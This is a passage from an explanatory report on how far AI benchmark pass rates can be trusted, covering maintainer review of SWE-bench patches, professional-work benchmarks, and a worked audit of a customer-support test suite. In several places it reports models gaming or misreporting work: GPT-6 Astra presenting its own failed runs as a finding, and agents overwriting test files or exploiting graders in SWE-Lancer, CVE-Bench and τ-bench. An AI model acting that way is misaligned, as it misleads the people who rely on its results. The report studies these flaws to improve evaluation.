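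The adjustment uses the earlier correction for grading errors, (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Neither assumption is certain. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these are already in their projects, and accepted them for that reason. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

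METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the Wilson interval for that figure runs from 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 15 points at the low end and 29 at the high end, so it's substantial either way.

The maintainers also rated how much progress each patch made towards one they would accept. They rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more, which suggests that many of their objections to human code were about finishing touches. When METR counted patches rated above 80% as successes, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their pass rates.

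### Why they rejected patches that passed

Maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes:

| Reason | Typical problem | Would better tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages another part of the project | Yes |
| Code quality | The code is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions | Mostly no |

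A patch rejected for either of the first two reasons is a false pass by the benchmark's own standard. But SWE-bench was not designed to measure code quality, so maintainers could still reject much of the code on those grounds even if a team fixed every weak test.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code didn't work. Claude Opus 4 gained few acceptances, but its results on many tasks improved from failing the tests to having only style problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing cleaner code. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, about the same as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

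The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so it is unclear whether their larger gaps reflect stricter projects or stricter maintainers.

There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it had the opposite sign.

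Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

METR had made a smaller comparison of test results and human review in 2025, but the two had very different designs:

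| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR's own staff | Project maintainers |
| Reviewers told who wrote the code | Yes | No |
| Human baseline | No | Yes |
| Average length of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |

Patch length alone could produce very different results. Suppose a reviewer has a 0.2% chance of objecting to each line. A 17-line patch would then pass review 97% of the time, and a 500-line patch 37%. If objections accumulate with length like this, the gap for large changes is probably wider than the 24 points in the later study.

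### Tests built from paid work

Another way to narrow the gap is to build tests from paid work. Hundreds of experts helped build the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, which cover a wide range of US occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark leaves out much of what real work requires. The muted effects are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Companies take time to adopt a tool and reorganise around it, so the economy would have changed little in those months even if GDPval were a perfect measure.

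The Remote Labor Index gives more direct evidence. People compare AI agents' work on freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, with a paid professional's work on the same projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Some of the increase may come from the newer models' stronger scaffolds.

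Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.2, so model age can't explain why one benchmark shows parity and the other 15.8%. Both benchmarks also use professional work as the standard. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ, since a freelance project can require a finished video or a 3D model. A claim that a model is as good as a professional therefore means little without a list of the tasks.

Even benchmarking specialists disagree about which tasks a benchmark should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government and real estate. GDPval suits an economist studying the whole labour market and GDPx suits someone following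 the strongest models, but the shop would learn little about its returns desk from either.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI can judge first-hand how well models do realistic work by giving them some of its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

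In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected every one of those outputs or sent it back for changes. If each output were graded pass or fail instead, the pass rate would be close to zero.

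The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with judgment. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

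The 65% excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes automation look further off than it is. The test is also small and covers a single employer, whose research work is not typical of office jobs.

Newer models haven't changed the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

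### Longer tasks are harder to measure

METR's time horizons show much faster progress, at least on work that software can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains in the skills needed for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

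The update added tasks that take people far longer, and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Extending the measurement to longer tasks is expensive because someone has to time people doing them. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

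With so few people per task, the human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes the trend more trustworthy than the horizons themselves, although ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out bias from METR using stronger people for harder tasks.

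The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks far more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

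The choice of grader can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In METR's estimates from its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the benchmark's tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

### Do rankings carry over?

A benchmark can give the wrong success rate for every model and still be useful to someone who only needs to choose between them. The strongest defence of benchmarks comes from Moritz Hardt, who argues that the ranking of models often carries over to new data even when their scores don't. ImageNet is the standard example, since models did markedly worse on newly collected pictures but kept their order.

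If new data are harder for every model, all the scores can fall while the order stays the same. Grading errors that affect all models equally don't usually change the order either.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, accepts that the order of models roughly carries over from benchmarks to real ability, but not the size of the gaps. A small step in score can correspond to a huge gain in usefulness, or to almost none. Results for three models from mid-2026 fit this well. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark that holds models to the standards of production code, and Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for its hardest section:

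| Model | FrontierCode, hardest section | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on FrontierCode, which tests difficult code, as on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. But Opus 4.8 scores more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode and only about a third higher on the Remote Labor Index. The matching order is also only modest evidence, because the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

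METR's maintainer study allows a stricter check, because both graders judged the same patches. These are its estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | By the benchmark's tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
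| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The same model ranks first under both standards. Of the ten possible pairs, six keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. All three reversals are among GPT-5, Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were within 8 minutes of one another by the benchmark's tests. The estimates are rough, and METR considers only the overall drop robust, so the exact order in the right-hand column may be partly noise. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if changing the standard usually preserves a large lead but often erases a small one.

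Buyers mostly choose between models with similar scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The two performed about equally well on Epoch's own work. Kan and colleagues ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx overall but found it poor at software engineering, so a team choosing a coding agent by the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

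Hardt's argument is also weaker when some developers have trained for the test and others haven't, because the scores then don't shift together. ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first to last among four base models when researchers counted its answers to leaked items as wrong. Training on a type of task can have a similar effect without any leak. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on those three measures.

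All three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers hadn't concentrated on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change. But if training does raise checkable skills faster than others, a suite of checkable tasks will favour whichever developer trained hardest on them, even over a rival whose model is better at everything else.

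### Working with a person

Tests can also make a model look less useful than it is. A patch that passes the tests is less useful if it doesn't meet the maintainers' unstated standards, but a person working with the model can state those standards, point out mistakes and ask for another version. A test that allows one attempt and no feedback can't measure how much this improves the patch.

How much a person gains depends on how long checking takes. Suppose someone needs *h* minutes to do a job and *v* minutes to review the model's attempt, and a share *p* of attempts are good enough. If the person redoes the rest from scratch, the average time per job is

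*v* + (1 − *p*)*h*

This is less than *h* when *p* is greater than *v*/*h*. For a 60-minute job with a 10-minute review, the model saves time if more than 17% of its attempts are acceptable. If 25% are acceptable, the job takes 55 minutes on average. That falls to 25 minutes if the person can repair a bad attempt in 20 minutes instead of starting again. But if the review takes 50 minutes, even a model that succeeds 80% of the time makes the job take longer on average. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad attempt.

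In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR now thinks the slowdown is slightly less surprising because maintainers would reject some of the code that passes the tests. Developers can easily lose the time a model saves them if they have to find and fix problems the tests missed.

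Epoch AI's tasks include both kinds of work. An overcrowded chart is obvious at a glance, so a designer loses little by letting the model try first. The mistaken token budget is harder to spot because the write-up presents the missing answers as a result, and a reviewer would have to check the experiment's settings to find the mistake.

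## How can a test suite be checked before its pass rate is believed?

A team with a new pass rate should start with the cheapest checks, because some suites fail them within minutes. Grading an empty reply costs almost nothing, while marking a sample of real replies takes hours of staff time. This is a sensible order:

| Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim that the score has to support | Missing kinds of case, or an unsuitable grading or totalling rule |
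| 2. Submit trivial answers, such as an empty reply | Passes that require no ability |
| 3. Submit good answers and deliberately damaged ones | The kinds of mistake that the grader makes |
| 4. Mark samples of real passes and failures by hand | How far grading errors move the pass rate |
| 5. Try reworded and newly written cases | Dependence on the wording or content of the old cases |
| 6. Read transcripts | Cheating, broken tools and misunderstood instructions |
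| 7. Repeat the run | Results that depend on luck |

### Writing down the claim

Suppose the shop wants to claim that at least 90% of the model's replies about returns and deliveries are correct and fit to send unedited. A rule that checks for "30 days" doesn't measure whether a reply is fit to send. If some customers attach photographs of damaged goods and no test case includes one, the shop has to exclude those customers from the claim.

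Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and list what they leave out. It also warns that automated grading leads evaluators to favour abilities that software can score easily. The shop could end up with dozens of test cases about dates and none about calming an angry customer.

The same guidance recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the plan before collecting results. The shop would choose the cases, the grader and the 90% target before running the model. Engineers who choose the target after seeing a pass rate of 85% may well decide that 80% is enough.

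### Trivial answers

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes these tasks if the agent leaves the database unchanged, so the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o had scored.

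Real customers make impossible requests, so these tasks belong in the benchmark, but they make the overall pass rate hard to interpret. An agent that passes 50 of every 100 airline tasks may have passed all 38 impossible ones and only 12 of the other 62 (19%), or none of the impossible ones and 50 of the other 62 (81%). Separate pass rates for possible and impossible tasks would show which. The grader could also require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

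An agent that copies out the whole database also passes a few τ-bench tasks, because the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text. The shop's engineers should test for this by submitting the entire returns policy as the reply to every case. They should also try an empty reply, the word "No" and a one-line apology, each on every case. If the apology passes 30 of the 200 cases, they should read those 30 and decide whether an apology is the right answer to any of them.

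### Good answers and damaged ones

Programmers check their tests by mutation testing. They make copies of a working program, put one small fault in each, and count how many of the faulty copies the tests catch. The shop can do the same with answers. Its staff approve the reply "You can get a refund within 30 days of delivery", then reword it once and damage it in four ways. These are the verdicts from the shop's three assertions on the refund question, assuming that the model grader finds every version polite:

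| Version of the reply | Right verdict | Threshold 0.6 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have thirty days from delivery to get a refund." | pass | pass | fail |
| "You can get a refund within 14 days of delivery." | fail | pass | fail |
| "You can't get a refund within 30 days of delivery." | fail | pass | pass |
| "You can get a refund within 30 days of purchase." | fail | pass | pass |
| "You can get a refund within 30 days of delivery, and we pay the postage." | fail | pass | pass |

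With the threshold, the suite catches none of the four damaged replies. Without it, the suite catches one and rejects the correct rewording. The exercise takes a few minutes, and each wrong verdict points to a missing assertion: one for negation, one for the start of the 30 days and one for invented promises.

A grader that catches 80% of planted mistakes may still miss more than 20% of a model's real ones, because the model may make different mistakes. Someone also has to check that each change makes the reply wrong. For example, a reply changed to say that the shop pays for return postage is correct if the shop does pay for it.

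Damaged answers can expose faults in agent tests too. Some tasks in CVE-Bench, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, require the agent to attack a database by making it pause and learning its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. In another part of the benchmark, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a fault. They found that agents could contact the target server directly instead of making the web application do it, and closing that route cut success rates by 10%.

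### Auditing the customer-support suite

The shop's suite passed 170 of 200 replies. An earlier example simply assumed that 160 of the replies were correct, but in practice staff have to mark some to find out. They take a random 40 of the 170 passes and a random 20 of the 30 failures, and mark them without seeing the grader's verdicts. Six of the 40 passes turn out to be wrong, and four of the 20 failures turn out to be right. Scaled up to the whole suite, that gives

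correct replies = 170 × 34/40 + 30 × 4/20 = 144.5 + 6 = 150.5

So about 150 of the 200 replies, or 75%, are correct. Checking only the passes would have missed the six or so correct replies among the failures.

Each sample has its own sampling error, which shrinks as staff mark a larger share of the group:

SE² = 170² × (0.85 × 0.15/40) × (1 − 40/170) + 30² × (0.2 × 0.8/20) × (1 − 20/30)

The standard error is 8.5 replies, or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 84%, which just excludes the reported 85%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passes, where six errors in 40 are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 7% to 29%.

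Marking the other 140 replies at two minutes each would take less than five hours and give the exact figure for these 200. The shop would still be unsure about future customers. If the 200 messages are a random sample, the interval for all similar messages is 65% to 86% with 60 replies marked and about 69% to 81% with all 200 marked.

The audit also gives estimates of the grader's two error rates. The grader passes 144.5 of the 150.5 correct replies, so *s* is 0.96, and 25.5 of the 49.5 wrong ones, so *f* is 0.52. A grader that accepts about half of wrong replies needs repair, and engineers should start with the six false passes. After changing the assertions, they can regrade the 200 stored replies without running the model again. Staff should then mark a fresh sample, because the new assertions may catch those six mistakes but miss others.

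### What a 72% pass rate on new cases means

Suppose the shop writes 100 new cases from recent messages, and the model passes 72. It would be easy to conclude that the new result confirms the audit, since 72% is close to 75%. But 75% is an estimate of how many replies are *correct*, and 72% is how many the grader *passed*. What the new figure means depends on what the engineers did to the grader in the meantime:

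| Grader used on the new cases | Estimated share of correct replies |
|---|---|
| Repaired, and now almost always right | 72% |
| Unchanged, with *s* = 0.96 and *f* = 0.52 as before | 46% |
| Unchanged, with 15% of passes wrong and 20% of failures right as before | 67% |

With the repaired grader, the Wilson interval is 63% to 80%. That includes 75%, so there is no sign that the model does worse on new messages.

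With the old grader, the right comparison is between 72% and 85%. The drop is 13 points, with an interval of 3 to 23, so it is probably real. The second row of the table is a better guess than the third because the 15% won't stay the same. If a model makes more mistakes and the grader still accepts half of them, a larger share of the passes will be wrong. But the 46% is very rough, with a standard error of about 10 points from the 100 new cases alone, before counting the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. Staff could mark all 100 replies in an afternoon, which would be much better than relying on either guess.

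Rewording the old cases can help explain a drop. If the model passes 84% of the reworded versions, the old wording wasn't helping it, and the new messages probably cover subjects the old ones didn't.

### Transcripts and repeated runs

A transcript records everything the model wrote and did during a run. The International Network recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results, because a failure may come from a formatting error or a refusal. It also suggests comparing the scores from a small first run with published scores, because a hosting company may serve a degraded version of a model.

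A team with thousands of long transcripts needs models to help review them. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes CAISI's search for cheating, in which three reviewer models each received the transcript, the intended solution, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5. A run that one reviewer rates 10 and the other two rate 1 averages 4 and isn't counted, so people should also check some runs that average below 5.

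Reading transcripts can reveal costly mistakes that a pass rate does not show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model studied.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. If the shop does the same, it may find that one model fails the same 30 cases every time, while another with the same pass rate fails a different 30 in each run. With the first model, the shop can send the difficult messages to staff, but with the second it can't know which ones to send.

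### Published standards

Several organisations have published checklists for this kind of work. They differ in what they require and in the evidence behind them:

| Document | Main requirements | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench (2024) | 46 practices, from a benchmark's design to its retirement | Ratings of 24 benchmarks |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) | Only agents with the ability can do the task, the grader recognises success, and reports state known flaws | Ratings of ten benchmarks, with experiments on the flaws |
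| NIST AI 800-2, draft (2026) | Clear objectives, a documented and debugged run, statistical analysis and qualified claims | CAISI's experience of testing models, and NIST's research on measurement |
| International Network guidance (2026) | Graders checked against people, separate data for tuning, full logs | NIST's draft and members' experience |

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. Some of these benchmarks have since improved or gone out of use.

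The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from Zhu and colleagues, has the most direct evidence. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Besides those in τ-bench, the errors included:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files, even though a password protects them | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
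| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section (using a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent *could* gain by cheating, while the KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real systems, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless.

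These experiments are good evidence that individual checklist items matter, but weaker evidence that a benchmark's total checklist score, which gives one point per item, is meaningful. A benchmark could meet every item except the one about keeping agents away from the answers and still rate highly, even though any agent could score 100% on it. It is better to treat the most serious items as requirements. The checklist also has less on how to define an ability than *Measuring what Matters*, so a team may need both.

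NIST took comments on its draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. In early December, the NIST centre's news page listed newer drafts but no final version of AI 800-2. The draft treats the number of runs per case as a trade-off between cost and precision. The Princeton University researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts and simulated faults such as timeouts. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They describe these findings as preliminary.

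The International Network's guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover building new tests or testing agents in depth. Another NIST draft may be more useful to the shop. ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations.

### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Checklists are voluntary, and a buyer who sees only a score can't tell whether anyone followed one. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with

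- the results of a manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- the steps taken to limit leaks, and the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. The coding company Cursor, for example, launched its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't check.

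Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its audit findings without saying which tasks were broken. Without that information, a model's overall score on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't show how many of the sound tasks it passed. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 tasks are broken and 531 are sound. If the model passed all 200 broken tasks, it passed 387 of the sound ones, or 73%. If all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed every sound one. If each task were labelled as broken or sound, anyone with the model's results could calculate its exact pass rate on the sound tasks.

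One objection to such audits is their cost. OpenAI's second audit took 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each flagged task, which few academic groups could afford. But they could review 100 random tasks and estimate the share of broken ones to within about 9 percentage points. That would be enough to warn readers about the test suite, but not to produce a cleaner subset of it. OpenAI's investigator agents agreed with its engineers on the type of flaw in 74% of cases, so agents can help narrow the search, but people still have to make the final decisions.

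An audit trail could also leak private test cases. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), favours openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold some test data. They could give the public a description of the data and some invented examples, and give trusted bodies more detail. An outside body can also hold the private cases. NIST has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from early results on so few datasets.

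The third objection is that labels for individual tasks would help developers train for the test. A list of hidden requirements is close to a list of hints, and ISED notes that developers can use published test sets to generate more training data of the same kind. This is a strong reason to keep labels private while a benchmark is in use and its tasks are secret, but it applies only weakly to SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, which anyone could already train on and which OpenAI no longer recommends. Publishing the labels when a benchmark is retired would at least let people reinterpret the old scores.

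### Keeping a suite useful

A suite that passes every check in January can be out of date by June. If the shop shortens its returns period to 14 days, every assertion that requires "30 days" will reject correct replies. OSWorld's tasks broke for the same reason, because their tests were written for older versions of the websites.

New test cases drawn from real failures help stop old mistakes from coming back, but they can't show how ordinary customers fare. The shop therefore needs both a regression suite of past failures and a random sample of recent messages for estimating performance.

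Each score should also be logged with the version of the suite that produced it. The International Network suggests numbering versions as software developers do, so that 2.0.0 marks a change of design, 1.1.0 an addition and 1.0.1 a bug fix. The log should include the model version, the hosting company, the prompt, the settings and the version of the code. Suppose the score falls from 85% to 75% in the month when the engineers repair the grader. Without a record of the repair, the model would seem to have got worse. The engineers can regrade the previous month's stored replies with the repaired grader to check whether it did.

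When every candidate model passes 198 or more of the 200 cases, the suite is saturated. Its cases can move to the regression suite, and harder ones should replace them in the suite used to compare models.

### Tuning the prompt until the suite passes

A suite's pass rate can also become misleading as engineers use the suite to choose and revise prompts. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on 200 cases through luck alone. Prompts tested on the same cases tend to pass and fail together, so the gain from luck would be smaller. Engineers who read the failures can inflate the score much more. They could add a sentence to the prompt for each of the 30 failed cases and reach 100% without making the model any better at messages outside the suite.

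Tuning prompts on test cases is a legitimate way to improve them, but those cases can't also provide independent evidence of the improvement. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that NIST discusses this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

The International Network calls failing to separate tuning cases from final test cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a few cases for exploring and 70% to 80% for tuning, and holding back 20% to 30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is finished. If the shop has 200 cases, that could mean 4 for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 held back. A score of 85% on 50 cases has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the shop would do better to collect more messages. With 2,000 cases, it wouldn't need 1,400 for tuning and could hold back many more.

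If the engineers read the failures among the 50 held-back cases and change the prompt in response, those cases have become tuning cases too, and the shop needs to hold back new ones.

Testing the original prompt on the new cases as well can show whether tuning caused the drop from 85% to 72%. Suppose the shop gets these pass rates, all with the same grader:

| | 200 old cases | 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|
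| Original prompt | 70% | 69% |
| Tuned prompt | 85% | 72% |

The original prompt does about equally well on both sets, so the new cases don't seem to be harder. Tuning raised the score by 15 points on the old cases and by 3 on the new ones, which suggests that about 12 points of the improvement apply only to the messages the engineers had been working on. With only 100 new cases, the shop can't be sure that the other 3 points aren't due to chance.
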